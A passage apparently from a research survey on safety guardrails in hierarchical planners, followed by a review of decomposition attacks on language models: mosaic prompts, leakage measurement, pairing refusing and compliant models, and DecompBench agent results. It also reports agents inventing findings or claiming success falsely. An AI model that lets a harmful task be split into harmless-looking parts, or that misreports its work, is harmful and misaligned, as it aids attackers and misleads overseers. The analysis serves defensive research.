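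A real machine doesn't follow a route exactly, though. Herbert, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *FaSTrack*, deal with vehicles whose planner uses a much simpler model of motion than the vehicle actually obeys. Before the vehicle moves, a computer works out a pursuit game between the two models. The planner's simple model tries to get away, the detailed model of the vehicle tries to stay close to it, and wind or other disturbances do as much damage as their assumed limits allow. If s is the vehicle's state and p the planner's, the game depends only on the difference between them,

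r = s − Qp

where Q matches up the variables that the two models have in common. The solution is a function V(r), the greatest distance that will ever open up between the vehicle and the plan if they start with difference r and the vehicle tracks as well as it can. When V settles to a fixed value as the game gets longer, its minimum gives a tracking error bound. A vehicle that starts within this bound can stay within it indefinitely.

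During the trip, the planner enlarges every obstacle by the bound and finds a path around them. The vehicle may use any controller while it is well inside the bound, but near the edge it switches to a safety controller calculated in advance. Suppose the bound for a drone, including its own size, is 30 cm. A doorway 1 metre wide leaves a 40 cm strip for the planned path. In a doorway 50 cm wide, the enlarged sides overlap, so the planner treats it as closed even if the drone could get through on a calm day.

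In return, the drone cannot hit an obstacle it has sensed, whatever path the planner chooses around the enlarged obstacles. The bound depends on the two models, not on the path, so engineers can change the planning method without repeating the proof. The guarantee assumes that the detailed model is right, disturbances stay within their limits, obstacles don't move and V has settled. Herbert and colleagues demonstrated the method in simulation, using a ten-variable model of a quadrotor in wind that followed a path planned with a three-variable model. A later version of the paper, *FaSTrack* (2021), adds a car and a second quadrotor, each with a different planning method. It leaves open how to tell in advance when V will settle, and leaves sensing errors to future work.

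Tracking margins allow for differences between the planned and actual routes, but they only protect against harms that the upper level can describe. The margin here covers collisions because the planner's simple model includes position. The planner's three-variable path doesn't include the quadrotor's tilt, so a limit on tilt, which might matter if the quadrotor were carrying the soup, would need its own analysis.

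### Danger beyond the lower level's horizon

A robot can follow a safe route closely and still end up where it cannot continue safely. Suppose the hotel robot uses 1% of its battery every 10 metres, and the upper level, which doesn't track the battery, sends it to a guest house 600 metres away. The lower level plans 50 metres at a time and forbids any plan that runs the battery flat. Every plan on the way out passes this check. The robot arrives with 40% of its charge, turns round, and first predicts a flat battery when it is still 250 metres from the charger. It can go another 50 metres at most, and if it stops on the hotel's driveway, it may block an ambulance.

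The usual repair is to require every short plan to end in a control-invariant set. This is a set C of harmless states that the agent can always stay inside if it acts correctly. In symbols, if f(s, a, ξ) is the state that follows s when the agent takes action a and the disturbance is ξ, then

for every s in C, there is an action a such that f(s, a, ξ) is in C for every possible ξ

For the robot, C could contain every state in which it has enough charge to drive back to the charger, plus a reserve for hills. From any such state, it can drive towards the charger, reducing its charge and the remaining distance together, and stay there once it arrives. Even without a reserve, the rule makes the robot turn back at 500 metres.

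This protects the robot far beyond its planning horizon. Suppose the robot has a plan of five actions that ends in C, and it carries out the first one. If its predictions are correct, the other four still lead to C, and by the definition of C there is a fifth action that keeps it there. The robot therefore has a new five-action plan that ends in C. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the robot always has such a plan. Control engineers call this property recursive feasibility. It means the planner doesn't have to check what happens after a plan reaches C.

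Mootz and two co-authors used a set of this kind in their safety filter, made up of the states recoverable under one fixed backup policy. Such a set usually leaves out states from which a better policy could recover, but a computer can test membership by simulating the backup policy.

In *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) propose the same principle for systems built on large, general-purpose models. They define a safe set of states and permit only actions that keep the system inside it whatever the user or the surroundings do, so that a system that starts in the set never leaves it (forward invariance). Their formula achieves this only if the safe set is control-invariant, meaning that every state in it has at least one such action. If the set contains every state that isn't yet harmful, the system can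 reach a point where no permitted action remains, as the robot does on its way back from the guest house. For this case, they suggest generating another proposal, postponing the response or using a prepared fallback. A chatbot can usually postpone a reply safely, but waiting doesn't help a robot with 5% of its charge left.

Control-invariant sets take a lot of computation to find. FaSTrack stores its solution on a grid that covers every combination of the relevant variables. With 50 points for each variable, four variables need about 6 million grid points and ten need about 10¹⁷, so engineers try to divide a large system into smaller ones and analyse them separately. A control-invariant set also shrinks as the assumed disturbances grow, and a very cautious assumption about them can leave it empty.

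### Subgoals chosen before the lower level has checked them

The rule about returning to the charger makes the lower level reject the guest house, but only after the upper level has chosen it. This problem extends well beyond safety. In *Decomposed Hierarchical Planning*, a set of slides on household robots, Wolfe, Marthi and Russell list the decisions involved in tidying a room, from which object to put away next down to the force in each joint. These decisions depend on one another. For instance, where an object will go in the cupboard may limit how the robot can grasp it. Wolfe and colleagues warn that a planner that decides strictly from the top down can produce a plan that is arbitrarily worse than the best one.

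Suppose the upper level of a top-down planner is choosing between subgoal A, with a cost of 10, and subgoal B, with a cost of 12. The safest route to A adds a guardrail cost of 8, while one route to B adds none. The planner picks A because 10 is less than 12, and ends up with a total cost of 18 when B would have given 12. It would still pick A if the safest route there had a guardrail cost of 8,000, because this cost enters only after the choice. The lower level would then take the dangerous route if the guardrail were a penalty, or have no permitted plan if it were a hard constraint.

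In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, both levels replan as the arm moves, so the upper level can choose a new subgoal from each new position. But it receives no information about the results of the lower level's search. If a guardrail blocked every route and the arm didn't move, nothing would lead the upper level to choose a different subgoal the next time. The paper leaves feedback from the lower level to future work.

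LeCun's preferred remedy in his 2022 paper is to optimise both levels together. In the example, the planner would then compare the totals of 18 and 12 and choose B. But designers introduced the hierarchy largely to avoid such a search. A task might have five stages, with ten possible subgoals at each stage and 1,000 detailed ways to reach each subgoal. An exhaustive top-down planner would compare 100,000 sequences of subgoals and then 5,000 detailed plans, while a joint search would have to compare 10²⁰ combinations. Gradient-based planners don't list every combination, but they can settle on a plan that is best only among similar ones.

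A less demanding remedy is to send rejected subgoals back to the upper level. Vega-Brown and Roy describe this as a familiar approach in robotics, where the planner revises its upper-level plan when it can't find movements that fit. They also mention a planner by Leslie Kaelbling and Tomás Lozano-Pérez that settles lower-level decisions arbitrarily and relies on being able to reverse them. That is reasonable when a robot puts a cup on the wrong shelf, but not when it could scald someone, because the injury can't be reversed. For safety, the rejection has to come before the robot acts, so the lower level must check the whole series of subgoals in advance. This again requires detailed predictions over a long period, which learned world models make least reliably.

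Both remedies also let the upper level's search exploit blind spots in the guardrail, much as a planner can exploit errors in its world model. The search may then split a harmful goal into steps that each pass the guardrail, without anyone intending it. This risk has not been tested in hierarchical planners like LeCun's.

### When local checks imply a safe plan

If the lower level could carry out every plan the upper level produces, no plan would need to go back to the upper level for revision. *The Downward Refinement Property* (Bacchus and Yang, 1991) examines when this happens. A hierarchy has the downward refinement property if the planner can turn every upper-level solution into a detailed one without revising any upper-level decision. The paper covers planners like ABSTRIPS, an early program that first planned with only the most important preconditions of each action and added the rest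 later. It gives conditions that guarantee the property and that a computer can check in a reasonable time.

In a later report, *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, Bacchus and Yang call the downward refinement property a strong requirement that practical problems seldom satisfy. They then model how much a planner must search when each upper-level solution has only some probability of working at the lower level. In the simplest case, if each solution independently has a 1 in 10 chance of working, the planner tries ten on average to find one that works.

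The downward refinement property guarantees that at least one detailed version of the plan exists, but a guardrail has to cover whichever version the robot carries out. If the lower level treats safety as a hard constraint, that constraint keeps the robot safe, and the property ensures that the robot can still complete its task.

A stronger connection between levels would let a planner prove facts about the detailed plan while reasoning only about the coarse one. *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2024) defines such a connection in the situation calculus, a logic for describing actions and their effects. A mapping links the upper-level description to the detailed one, and the abstraction is sound if the two match step by step in a precise sense called bisimulation. The agent can then work out at the upper level whether an action is possible and what it will lead to, and its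 conclusions also hold at the detailed level. The paper gives necessary and sufficient conditions for checking whether a mapping is sound. If "the terrace door is blocked" is an upper-level fact with a correct translation, a proof that the coarse plan leaves the door clear also applies to the detailed plan. But if the levels are matched only between upper-level actions, the robot may still block the door partway through one.

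Engineers who verify large systems often use assume-guarantee contracts to combine local results. Each component has a contract of the form "if A holds, then G holds", where A is an assumption about everything around the component and G is what it guarantees in return. The hotel robot might have these two:

| Level | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | The lower level has kept its guarantee so far | The next subgoal is within 50 metres, on a mapped route, and leaves enough charge to return |
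| Lower | The subgoal meets those conditions, and people move no faster than a set speed | The robot stays within 30 cm of the route and a metre from people, and either reaches the subgoal or stops safely |

Because each level assumes what the other guarantees, the proof moves forward in time to avoid circular reasoning. A valid first subgoal lets the lower level keep its guarantee for the first stage, which supports the upper level's guarantee for the second subgoal, and so on. FaSTrack has the same structure. Its planner obeys the simple model's speed limits and avoids the enlarged obstacles, and its tracker stays within the error bound if the wind is no stronger than assumed. Together, these guarantees rule out a collision.

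For a plan with n subgoals, someone still has to prove that

G₁ and G₂ and … and Gₙ together imply G

where G is the property wanted for the whole plan. Suppose each Gᵢ means that no harmful state occurs during subgoal i. If the subgoals cover the whole plan, G follows immediately, because any harmful state would have to occur during one of them. When harm depends on a combination of events, such as closing both fire exits on the same day, every Gᵢ can hold while G fails. The contract for closing one exit must then include the assumption that the other is open. A limit on total safety cost likewise requires the designer to divide the budget among the subgoals.

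This formula is the most exact statement of when checks at each level cover the whole plan. But a designer has to write G down before anyone can prove it, so a plan may still cause a harm that nobody thought to include in G, even if every component satisfies its contract.

### Do these guarantees survive learned representations?

Most of these methods were developed for systems in which engineers chose the variables, and recent work is cautious about applying them where the variables are learned. Ramnauth and colleagues point out that task planners, motion planners and low-level controllers in robotics each enforce the constraints that suit their own level. Systems built on large models have similar layers, but they write that these systems lack "a unifying theory of how guarantees should compose" across them. They argue that a guarantee requires the layers to enforce constraints consistently,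 and that applying constraints independently at each layer is not enough.

Ramnauth and colleagues' own framework, Grounded Observer, doesn't supply the missing theory. One model proposes an action, and a separate observer scores it against written rules before it is carried out. The observer can take the whole interaction into account, and each rule has a tolerance. In one example, a reply to a frustrated user should score at least 0.50 for empathy. A reply that scores 0.47 passes with a tolerance of 0.05 but fails with one of 0.01. Ramnauth and colleagues have used the framework for small talk, for autism therapy at home and for calming difficult situations in schools, where it supervised whole activities as well as single replies. They say it offers no absolute formal guarantee, because it depends on selected features and an approximate picture of the state. An empathy score is also a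 much weaker basis for a proof than a physical measurement such as distance.

Learned world models also raise a problem that Wang and colleagues describe as the difference between task sufficiency and safety sufficiency. Two histories can lead to the same task predictions but differ in something that determines which action is safe. For the hotel robot, a pot with a clamped lid and one with a loose lid may take equally long to deliver, so a model that learns only what matters for delivery could give them the same latent. An upper level that plans with this latent cannot set a lower speed for the pot with the loose lid, and no contract can include a condition on the lid.

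Each repair needs information that is missing when the planner works in latents. To set a tracking margin, an engineer must be able to convert the difference between plan and reality into a distance from danger. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* measures differences between latents, but nobody has shown how large a difference means the arm is 30 cm off course, and there is no obvious way to enlarge an obstacle inside a latent. In the maze experiment by Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, scenes that called for opposite judgements had almost identical latents, so a small difference between latents doesn't always mean a small difference in danger. Worst-case bounds have the same problem, because they require listing everything the lower level might do in each of the real situations that share a latent.

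Control-invariant sets carry over best to learned systems, since a network can learn to estimate which states are recoverable. Ramnauth and colleagues explain that an estimate preserves safety if it lies entirely inside the true safe set, but may permit a violation if it extends beyond it. A learned estimate usually includes some unsafe states and leaves out some safe ones, so its designer needs evidence about these errors before claiming a guarantee.

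Guardrails at both levels also give less protection than they appear to if both read the same latent. Two independent checks that each miss 10% of hazards would together miss only 1%, but if both miss the same hazards because the encoder dropped them, the full 10% get past. Wang and colleagues warn of such common-mode failures in systems where prediction and evaluation share representations and data, and their warning applies equally to two levels that share a latent. This weakens LeCun's claim that guardrails "ensure safety at every level", at least for hierarchies built like the recent ones.

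*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, notes that the most important events, including safety-critical failures, may never appear in the training data. Training may therefore do little to make the latent representation keep the details that precede them. The paper recommends reconstructing the original observations from the latent to trace what the compression has lost. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* already decodes its subgoals into images for people to inspect, though the planner doesn't use the images. An engineer could check whether a hazard is still visible in such images, but only if somebody thought to look for it.

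It is more dependable to keep a few safety variables outside the latent and measure them directly. The hotel robot could have a range sensor to measure the distance to the nearest person, and the contracts at both levels could use that distance. The robot could then use tracking margins and control-invariant sets in their original form, regardless of what its encoder discards. This guarantee would cover the robot's distance from people, within the sensor's accuracy, but not whether the lid is loose.

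## What happens when harmful tasks given to language models are divided?

Most of the evidence on divided tasks comes from large language models, not planners. The usual safeguards for these models work much like a per-step check. Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests and add filters, often smaller language models, that block requests and answers that look harmful. If these safeguards judge each request separately, a user can try a decomposition attack, dividing a harmful task into parts that each look harmless and then combining the results.

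Researchers have shown repeatedly that the parts of a divided harmful task can pass safety checks. They have less evidence that the combined result does what the attacker wanted, and even less that the attacker couldn't have got that result another way.

### Mosaic prompts

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, gave an early account of the problem and called such attacks "mosaic prompts". They describe a filter as a function that returns a text unchanged if it belongs to a set P of permitted texts, and otherwise replaces it with a permitted text, such as a refusal. Someone may still be able to assemble a forbidden text w from permitted pieces:

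w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

Each piece e belongs to P, and S is the structure that connects them. If the user asks for each piece in a new conversation, the filter receives the pieces one at a time and never receives S, which may exist only in the user's head.

For example, suppose an office assistant must not tell Maya where her colleagues are holding her surprise party. She knows it will be on a Monday, for 40 people, at one of four restaurants. In one conversation she asks which of the four open on Mondays, and the assistant names two. In another she asks which can seat 40, and it again names two. Only one restaurant is on both lists, so Maya knows the venue. Neither answer mentions the party, and an assistant that refused such questions would be useless to anyone booking a table.

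A stricter filter doesn't remove the problem. Any text can be split into single letters, which a filter has to permit. But letters wouldn't help an attacker, who would already have to know the forbidden text to put them in order. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the user must know the structure and which pieces to ask for, as Maya knew the day and the number of guests, so an attack is useful only if the pieces supply something the user lacks. They recommend assessing that risk case by case. If the model's outputs are instructions to a tool, such as an email program, the tool may combine the pieces itself.

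Isaac Asimov described a similar loophole in his fictional laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm people. Several robots can together poison someone if each does something that seems innocent to it.

The paper calls defence against mosaic prompts futile in most cases, but its argument assumes that the filter has no access to the other conversations. A sequential monitor, which checks each request together with earlier ones, has that access if it can identify which requests belong together. The paper recommends borrowing from computer security, for instance by controlling who may use which functions. It offers arguments and examples but doesn't measure how often such attacks succeed.

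### An attacker who wants information

*Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of attacker. A "security adversary" tries to make the model produce a forbidden output, usually with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around its safety training. The attack either succeeds or fails. An "inferential adversary" wants to become more certain of the answer to a forbidden question and will use any output that helps. A model that resists every jailbreak could still be useful to an inferential adversary.

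To measure this help, let p₀ be the probability that the attacker gives to the correct answer before questioning the model, and p₁ the probability afterwards. Then

leakage = p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀)

Maya starts with four equally likely restaurants, so p₀ is 0.25. The first answer raises her probability for the right one to 0.5, which gives a leakage of 0.35 (using natural logarithms). The second raises it to 1, bringing total leakage to 1.39. Leakage is negative if the answers make the attacker less confident in the truth.

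The factor p₁ in front of the logarithm gives more weight to attackers who end up nearly certain. Without it, a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% would count as much as a rise from 10% to 90%, because both multiply the probability by nine. The factor makes the leakage about 0.02 for the first rise and 1.98 for the second.

In the experiment, a small language model played the attacker. It received a forbidden question, wrote three subquestions, and sent them to a larger model protected by filters. It noted the useful parts of the replies, asked up to three more subquestions, and then answered the original question. Whenever a filter flagged an exchange, the attacker received no reply.

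The questions came from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The researchers selected 126 biology, 283 chemistry and 335 cybersecurity questions that at least one of two filters flagged as unsafe, so a direct request would have failed. They left out questions on which the attacking model was already about 97% sure of one answer. For comparison, they adapted PAIR, a jailbreaking method in which an attacking model keeps rewriting a single prompt, and gave it the same limit of six exchanges.

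On average, all four of the larger models leaked more in response to the divided questions than to PAIR, and the divided questions triggered the filters less often. One of these models had gone through "unlearning", extra training meant to remove dangerous knowledge. Unlearning had cut its score on WMDP from 66% to 38%, where guessing would give 25%, but the attack still worked. A likely reason is that the subquestions were about ordinary facts that the training hadn't removed.

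The 2025 paper shows its leakage results only as charts. An earlier version, *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024), gives figures for a smaller experiment on biology and chemistry:

| Method | Attacking model | Leakage, biology | Leakage, chemistry | Flags per attack, biology / chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided questions | Mistral 7B | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.34 / 0.30 |
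| Divided questions | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.03 / 0.11 |
| PAIR | Mistral 7B | 0.43 | 0.32 | 1.15 / 2.07 |
| PAIR | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.13 / 0.58 |

An attacker who starts at 25% ends at about 81% with a leakage of 0.95, and at about 55% with a leakage of 0.43. The differences between the two methods were statistically significant except for Mistral 7B on chemistry. PAIR is a fairly simple jailbreak, so the comparison doesn't show that dividing questions beats jailbreaking in general.

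The attack also failed on some questions. The attacking model often left out context that the larger model needed, especially in cybersecurity questions about a particular piece of code. Some chemistry questions asked for a single fact that nobody could work out from other facts, so they couldn't be usefully divided, and the attacking model sometimes repeated the original question. Dividing a question helps only when its answer follows from other answers that the filter permits.

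### A limit on total leakage

Blocking forbidden answers doesn't stop an inferential adversary, so Glukhov and colleagues propose limiting leakage itself. Suppose a safeguard keeps the expected leakage of any single exchange below ε, whatever the user asks and whatever the user already believes. For k exchanges in separate conversations, they prove that

total leakage ≤ kε + D

where D measures how far the answers depend on one another, given what the attacker is trying to find out. If D is zero, six exchanges with a limit of 0.1 each leak at most 0.6 in total.

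The first term, kε, works like a cumulative cost and has the same weakness as the running total in the example of the two fire exits. Suppose the four restaurants are numbered 1 to 4. One clue gives a randomly chosen starting number, and another gives the number of places to count on from it, returning to 1 after 4. Maya learns nothing from either clue alone, so ε can be zero, yet the two together identify the restaurant. D therefore has to account for the entire leak, and a provider who added up only the separate leakages would conclude that nothing had leaked.

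Their simplest safeguard returns the model's answer with probability t and otherwise returns a blank. If Lmax is the largest expected leakage that any single exchange could cause, the safeguard needs

t = ε / Lmax

or t = 1 if ε is larger than Lmax. Suppose Lmax is 1, D is zero and the provider wants to keep total leakage below 0.6. If each user may ask six questions, ε is 0.1 and the model answers one question in ten. If each user may ask 60, it answers one in a hundred.

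Honest users lose just as much, because a blank answer is worthless to them and the model's usefulness falls to a fraction t of what it was. A provider could apply the safeguard only to sensitive topics, but it would then face the original problem of recognising which innocent-looking questions belong to a harmful project.

The researchers also prove more generally that, under any safeguard of this kind, an honest user can learn little about a question whose answer is the forbidden information itself. The safeguard limits a caterer who needs the address of Maya's party almost as much as it limits Maya. The user can still learn things unrelated to the forbidden answer, or things that would make an attacker more confident in a harmless answer.

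These proofs draw on privacy research, where removing names from a database often fails to protect people because someone can identify them from a combination of other details. The proofs show what a guarantee would require, but a provider would have trouble using them because it would need to know Lmax for every possible question and attacker. A user with ten accounts could also ask ten times as many questions. The paper doesn't test the safeguard on a real model.

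### Combining a model that refuses with one that doesn't

An attacker can also give different parts of a task to different models. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) paired capable models that refused harmful requests with weaker ones that usually complied. The capable model did the difficult but harmless work, and the weaker model did the easy but harmful part. A filter on the capable model can't detect a harmful output here, because that model never produces one.

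The table gives success rates for four of their pairings. For each model alone, it shows the higher of two rates, one from giving the model the whole task and one from having it do all the parts.

| Task | Weaker model | Capable model | Weaker alone | Capable alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code with a deliberate security flaw | Llama 2 70B | Claude 3 Opus | 3.3% | 0% | 42.7% |
| Code with a deliberate security flaw | Mistral 7B | Claude 3 Opus | 24.3% | 0% | 49.7% |
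| Hacking scripts | Mixtral 8x7B | Claude 3 Opus | 10.8% | 1.5% | 21.5% |
| Explicit images in unrealistic settings | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | DALL-E 3 | 2% | 0% | 30% |

Dividing the flawed-code task did little on its own. When a single model did every part, Llama 2 70B's success rate rose only from 2.0% to 3.3%, and Mistral 7B's fell from 24.3% to 17.0%. The gains came from combining models with different strengths.

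Claude 3 Opus wrote the programming problems, and GPT-4 judged whether the code worked and contained the intended flaw. Jones and colleagues would have preferred human experts as judges, but there were 12,000 outputs to check. They also didn't try every available jailbreak on the capable models, and they accept that a good one might have worked better than the combination for some tasks.

The models are several generations old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. The paper's more lasting point is that a developer who tests a model only in isolation can miss harm the model makes possible when used with others. Releasing a new model can also change the risk from an older one that the developer has judged safe.

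### Agents that carry out the parts

In those experiments, the attacker had to collect the outputs and use them. A language model working as an agent can run commands, edit files and send messages, so the subtasks can together cause harm without anyone combining the outputs afterwards.

Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, tested this with DecompBench, a set of 253 harmful tasks in a simulated workplace that includes a database, a code repository, file storage and a chat service. They began with 101 hand-written outlines covering eight kinds of harm, such as data theft and financial crime. Each outline listed a task's steps and which steps depended on others. Each finished task had to be plainly harmful as a whole, need several dependent steps, divide into parts that were harmless in isolation, and be too difficult for a weak model without safety training.

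GPT-4o divided the tasks into 1,522 subtasks, with three to nine per task and an average of six. The researchers told it to keep signs of the harmful purpose out of every subtask. DecompBench therefore tests division and careful wording together, so its results don't show how much each contributes.

To check that the subtasks looked harmless, the researchers gave them to three guard models, which are language models trained to detect unsafe content. The models classified each subtask without the original task or the other subtasks, and on average labelled between 96.5% and 97.3% of the subtasks benign. One person then labelled a random sample of 150 subtasks and agreed with each model on at least 94%.

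The few subtasks that the guards flagged could still help a provider detect harmful tasks. If a guard flags 3% of subtasks at random, a task with six subtasks has about a 17% chance of at least one flag, and a provider that investigated every flag might notice it. The paper doesn't measure how many false alarms the same guards would raise on ordinary office work.

Seven agents attempted every task, once as a whole and once in parts. Between subtasks, the researchers cleared the conversation, as if each request came from a different account, but kept all the agent's changes to files and databases. A task counted as complete only if it passed every checkpoint. Fixed rules decided about three-quarters of the checkpoints, and GPT-4o judged the others, sometimes using material extracted by a program. A divided task counted as refused if the agent refused any of its parts.

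| Agent | Refused, whole | Refused, divided | Completed, whole | Completed, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 0% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 0% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 0% | 64.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 0% | 68.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

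Six of the agents refused about nine in ten of the harmful tasks when they received them whole, so these agents had clearly learned to recognise such tasks. When the same tasks were divided, no agent refused more than one in six.

The two most recent agents from OpenAI and Anthropic, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, refused more of the divided tasks and completed fewer than the older agents did. Better safety training explains only part of this, because Claude Opus 5 completed 25 percentage points fewer divided tasks than Claude Haiku 4.5 but refused only 8 points more. After reading records of the agents' work, Kothamasu and colleagues attributed the lower completion rates to overthinking. They ran each of the larger agents only once, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

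Most failures on divided tasks came from mistakes, such as a badly formed database command. An error in one subtask can also spoil all the later ones. In one case, an agent misread a colleague's reply and passed the wrong value to every later subtask, while reporting success throughout. Across three runs, GPT-5 mini failed 198 divided tasks without refusing, and in 57% of these the first error came in the last third of the subtasks. A partly completed attack can still do damage, and the agents passed 62% to 87% of all checkpoints on the divided tasks.

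The agents had no record of earlier requests, but the work they had done for those requests remained in the files and databases. A safeguard that inspected these might therefore detect some of these attacks, just as measuring the corridor revealed how many boxes the robot had already placed. DecompBench doesn't test such a safeguard.

### What does the attacker gain by dividing the task?

A high completion rate doesn't show that dividing a task helped the attacker, who might have succeeded without dividing it. DecompBench includes one control for this, in which a version of Llama 3.1 8B modified not to refuse attempted the undivided tasks. It refused nothing, but it completed no tasks and passed only 5.9% of the checkpoints, so the tasks need a more capable agent.

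But an attacker could choose a much better model than Llama 3.1 8B. Anyone can download Qwen3-Coder-30B, which completed 15.7% of the tasks without division, or GLM-5.3, which completed 53% of the divided tasks. Jones and colleagues note that further training can remove an open model's refusals, so a modified GLM-5.3 might complete many of the tasks whole. DecompBench doesn't include that comparison. Its results show that dividing tasks gets around a closed model's refusals, but not how much it helps an attacker who can already use a strong open model.

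The leakage experiments have a similar gap, because they compare the attacking model's beliefs before and after it questioned a larger model, but not with what it could have learned from a textbook or a search engine. Filters pass the subquestions largely because they ask for ordinary facts, which are often easy to find elsewhere. WMDP is also only a proxy for dangerous knowledge, and the experts consulted on it didn't consider its questions explicitly dangerous, so answering them correctly is far from being able to cause harm. However, a more skilled attacker with more than six exchanges could probably extract more than these small models did.

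DecompBench's results also depend on its tasks, all of which the researchers designed to be divisible. Division made less difference when they ran three of the agents on MT-AgentRisk, a set of 365 tasks adapted from other tests and not designed to be divisible. On that set, GPT-5 mini's refusal rate fell from 46.0% to 24.4% and its completion rate rose from 32.6% to 48.5%. Neither set of results shows what share of all harmful tasks an attacker could divide successfully. Kothamasu and colleagues add that DecompBench covers only English tasks for agents with tools, that nearly half of its tasks involve tampering with audit records or financial crime, and that real attackers may behave differently.

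*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives some evidence that attackers divide harmful tasks in practice. In it, Anthropic reports that a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state targeted about 30 organisations, and broke into a handful, by giving Anthropic's Claude model technical tasks that "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". The attackers also posed as security testers, and Claude sometimes exaggerated or invented its findings, so the case doesn't show how much division alone contributed.

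## How much of the language-model evidence applies to planners?

Decomposition attacks on language models succeed when each safety check receives only part of a harmful task. The same can happen to a planner if a user divides the task among several sessions or machines and combines the results, so most of the language-model evidence applies there. Less of it applies when the user gives the planner the whole goal, because the planner then has to predict the results of its own subgoals. The attack studies provide little evidence about cases where nobody wants harm but the planner's search finds a harmful plan with a low cost.

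### Words and consequences

The two kinds of system differ in four ways that matter for divided goals.

| | Language model with a filter | Planner with guardrail costs |
|---|---|---|
| What the check judges | The wording of a request or reply | The predicted state after each action |
| What carries over between requests | The conversation, until the user starts a new one, and any files the model has changed | The physical surroundings, as far as the planner's state records them |
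| Who combines the parts | Usually the user, sometimes a tool | The planner, unless the user has already divided the goal |
| Where the harm appears | Often only in the combined result, outside the conversation | In a predicted state, if the state includes the relevant detail |

The best reason to expect planners to resist decomposition attacks is that a guardrail can check a plan's predicted outcome instead of the wording of the request. Suppose a user asks a robot to tidy some boxes into a corridor, and the tidiest arrangement blocks a fire exit. A filter that checks only the request would allow it, but a guardrail on the corridor's clear width would reject the plan however the user worded the request, because the wording doesn't change the predicted width.

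The best reason for doubt is that a planner scores only what it predicts, which is normally the result of its own actions. If someone later combines two harmless results, the harm may not appear in any state the planner predicted.

A state can also leave out a harm that words describe easily. *SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested household robots in a simulator called AI2-THOR, which doesn't record whether an object is wet. The simulator's states therefore couldn't show whether a robot had poured water over something, so GPT-4 read the written plan and judged the likely result instead. A guardrail that used those states would miss the same harm.

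Memory matters in both kinds of system. A robot's surroundings don't reset between requests, but its planner may lose track of things its camera no longer shows. *Safe Task Planning with Long-Term Graph Memory for Embodied Agents* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studied this in simulated homes, using robots with a single forward-facing camera. In one task, the robot puts a saucepan on a stove and then has to turn the stove on, but the saucepan hides a nearby paper towel from the camera. The paper's system, SafeMem, keeps a graph of the objects the robot has seen and how they relate, such as the towel being near the stove. A language model checks each proposed action against the graph and can tell the planner to choose again.

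| What the checker could use | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|
| Graph of objects and their relations | 59% |
| Searchable text descriptions of earlier images | 38% |
| No memory | 21% |
| List of objects seen | 17% |
| All earlier images | 13% |

There were only 17 tasks, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Still, a complete set of images did no better than no memory, which suggests that a checker needs a record in which it can find the hazard. The planner in these tests was also set to ignore one objection in five, so that it and the checker wouldn't get stuck. When it obeyed every objection, safety violations fell from 6 of the 17 tasks to 3.

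### One harmful goal, divided by the planner

A user who wants a planner to pursue a harmful goal has to give it that goal. In designs like LeCun's, the task cost compares predicted states with the goal, so a guardrail could test the goal state before the planner chose any subgoals. If the upper level missed the harm, the lower level could still catch it, whatever the subgoals, provided it correctly predicted the harmful state and recognised it as harmful. Language-model filters don't have this advantage, because a user can leave the final result out of every request.

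The closest experiments involve language-model planners, in which a language model writes the plan and a robot or simulator carries it out. These systems have no guardrail cost. Their caution comes from the model's training, its instructions or a separate filter, so the results measure how well a language model recognises physical danger and don't test whether a guardrail cost works.

Yin and colleagues gave nine such planners 750 household tasks, of which 450 were hazardous to people or property. In the main tests, all nine used GPT-4 and received no safety instructions. The researchers matched the 300 short, explicit hazardous tasks with 300 safe tasks of similar length. The most cautious planner, ReAct, which reasons in writing before it acts, refused 10% of the explicit hazardous tasks. Six of the nine had refusal rates that round to zero.

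Some planners still did little damage, but mostly because they planned badly. The researchers compared each planner's results on safe and hazardous tasks to estimate how often it failed on purpose. Every planner refused or deliberately failed less than 23% of the hazardous tasks, and ordinary planning failures accounted for a larger share.

For another 100 hazards, Yin and colleagues wrote four instructions each, ranging from exact actions on named objects to a general statement of the harm. ReAct refused 19% of the most exact instructions and 48% of the most general ones. Another planner, LLM-Planner, refused 10% and 63%. This pattern matters for hierarchical planners because they turn general goals into exact actions. A language-based check would probably work best at the upper level, where the goal may name the harm. A guardrail on predicted states would work best at the lower level, which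 represents more physical detail, so a designer has a reason to use both.

The remaining 50 hazardous tasks were longer and required the planner to manage a risk along the way, for example by turning off a stove burner within two steps of turning it on. KARMA, a planner with a memory module, completed 70% of these tasks safely and 11% unsafely. The other eight planners completed between 2% and 50% safely, and five left more than half of the tasks unfinished.

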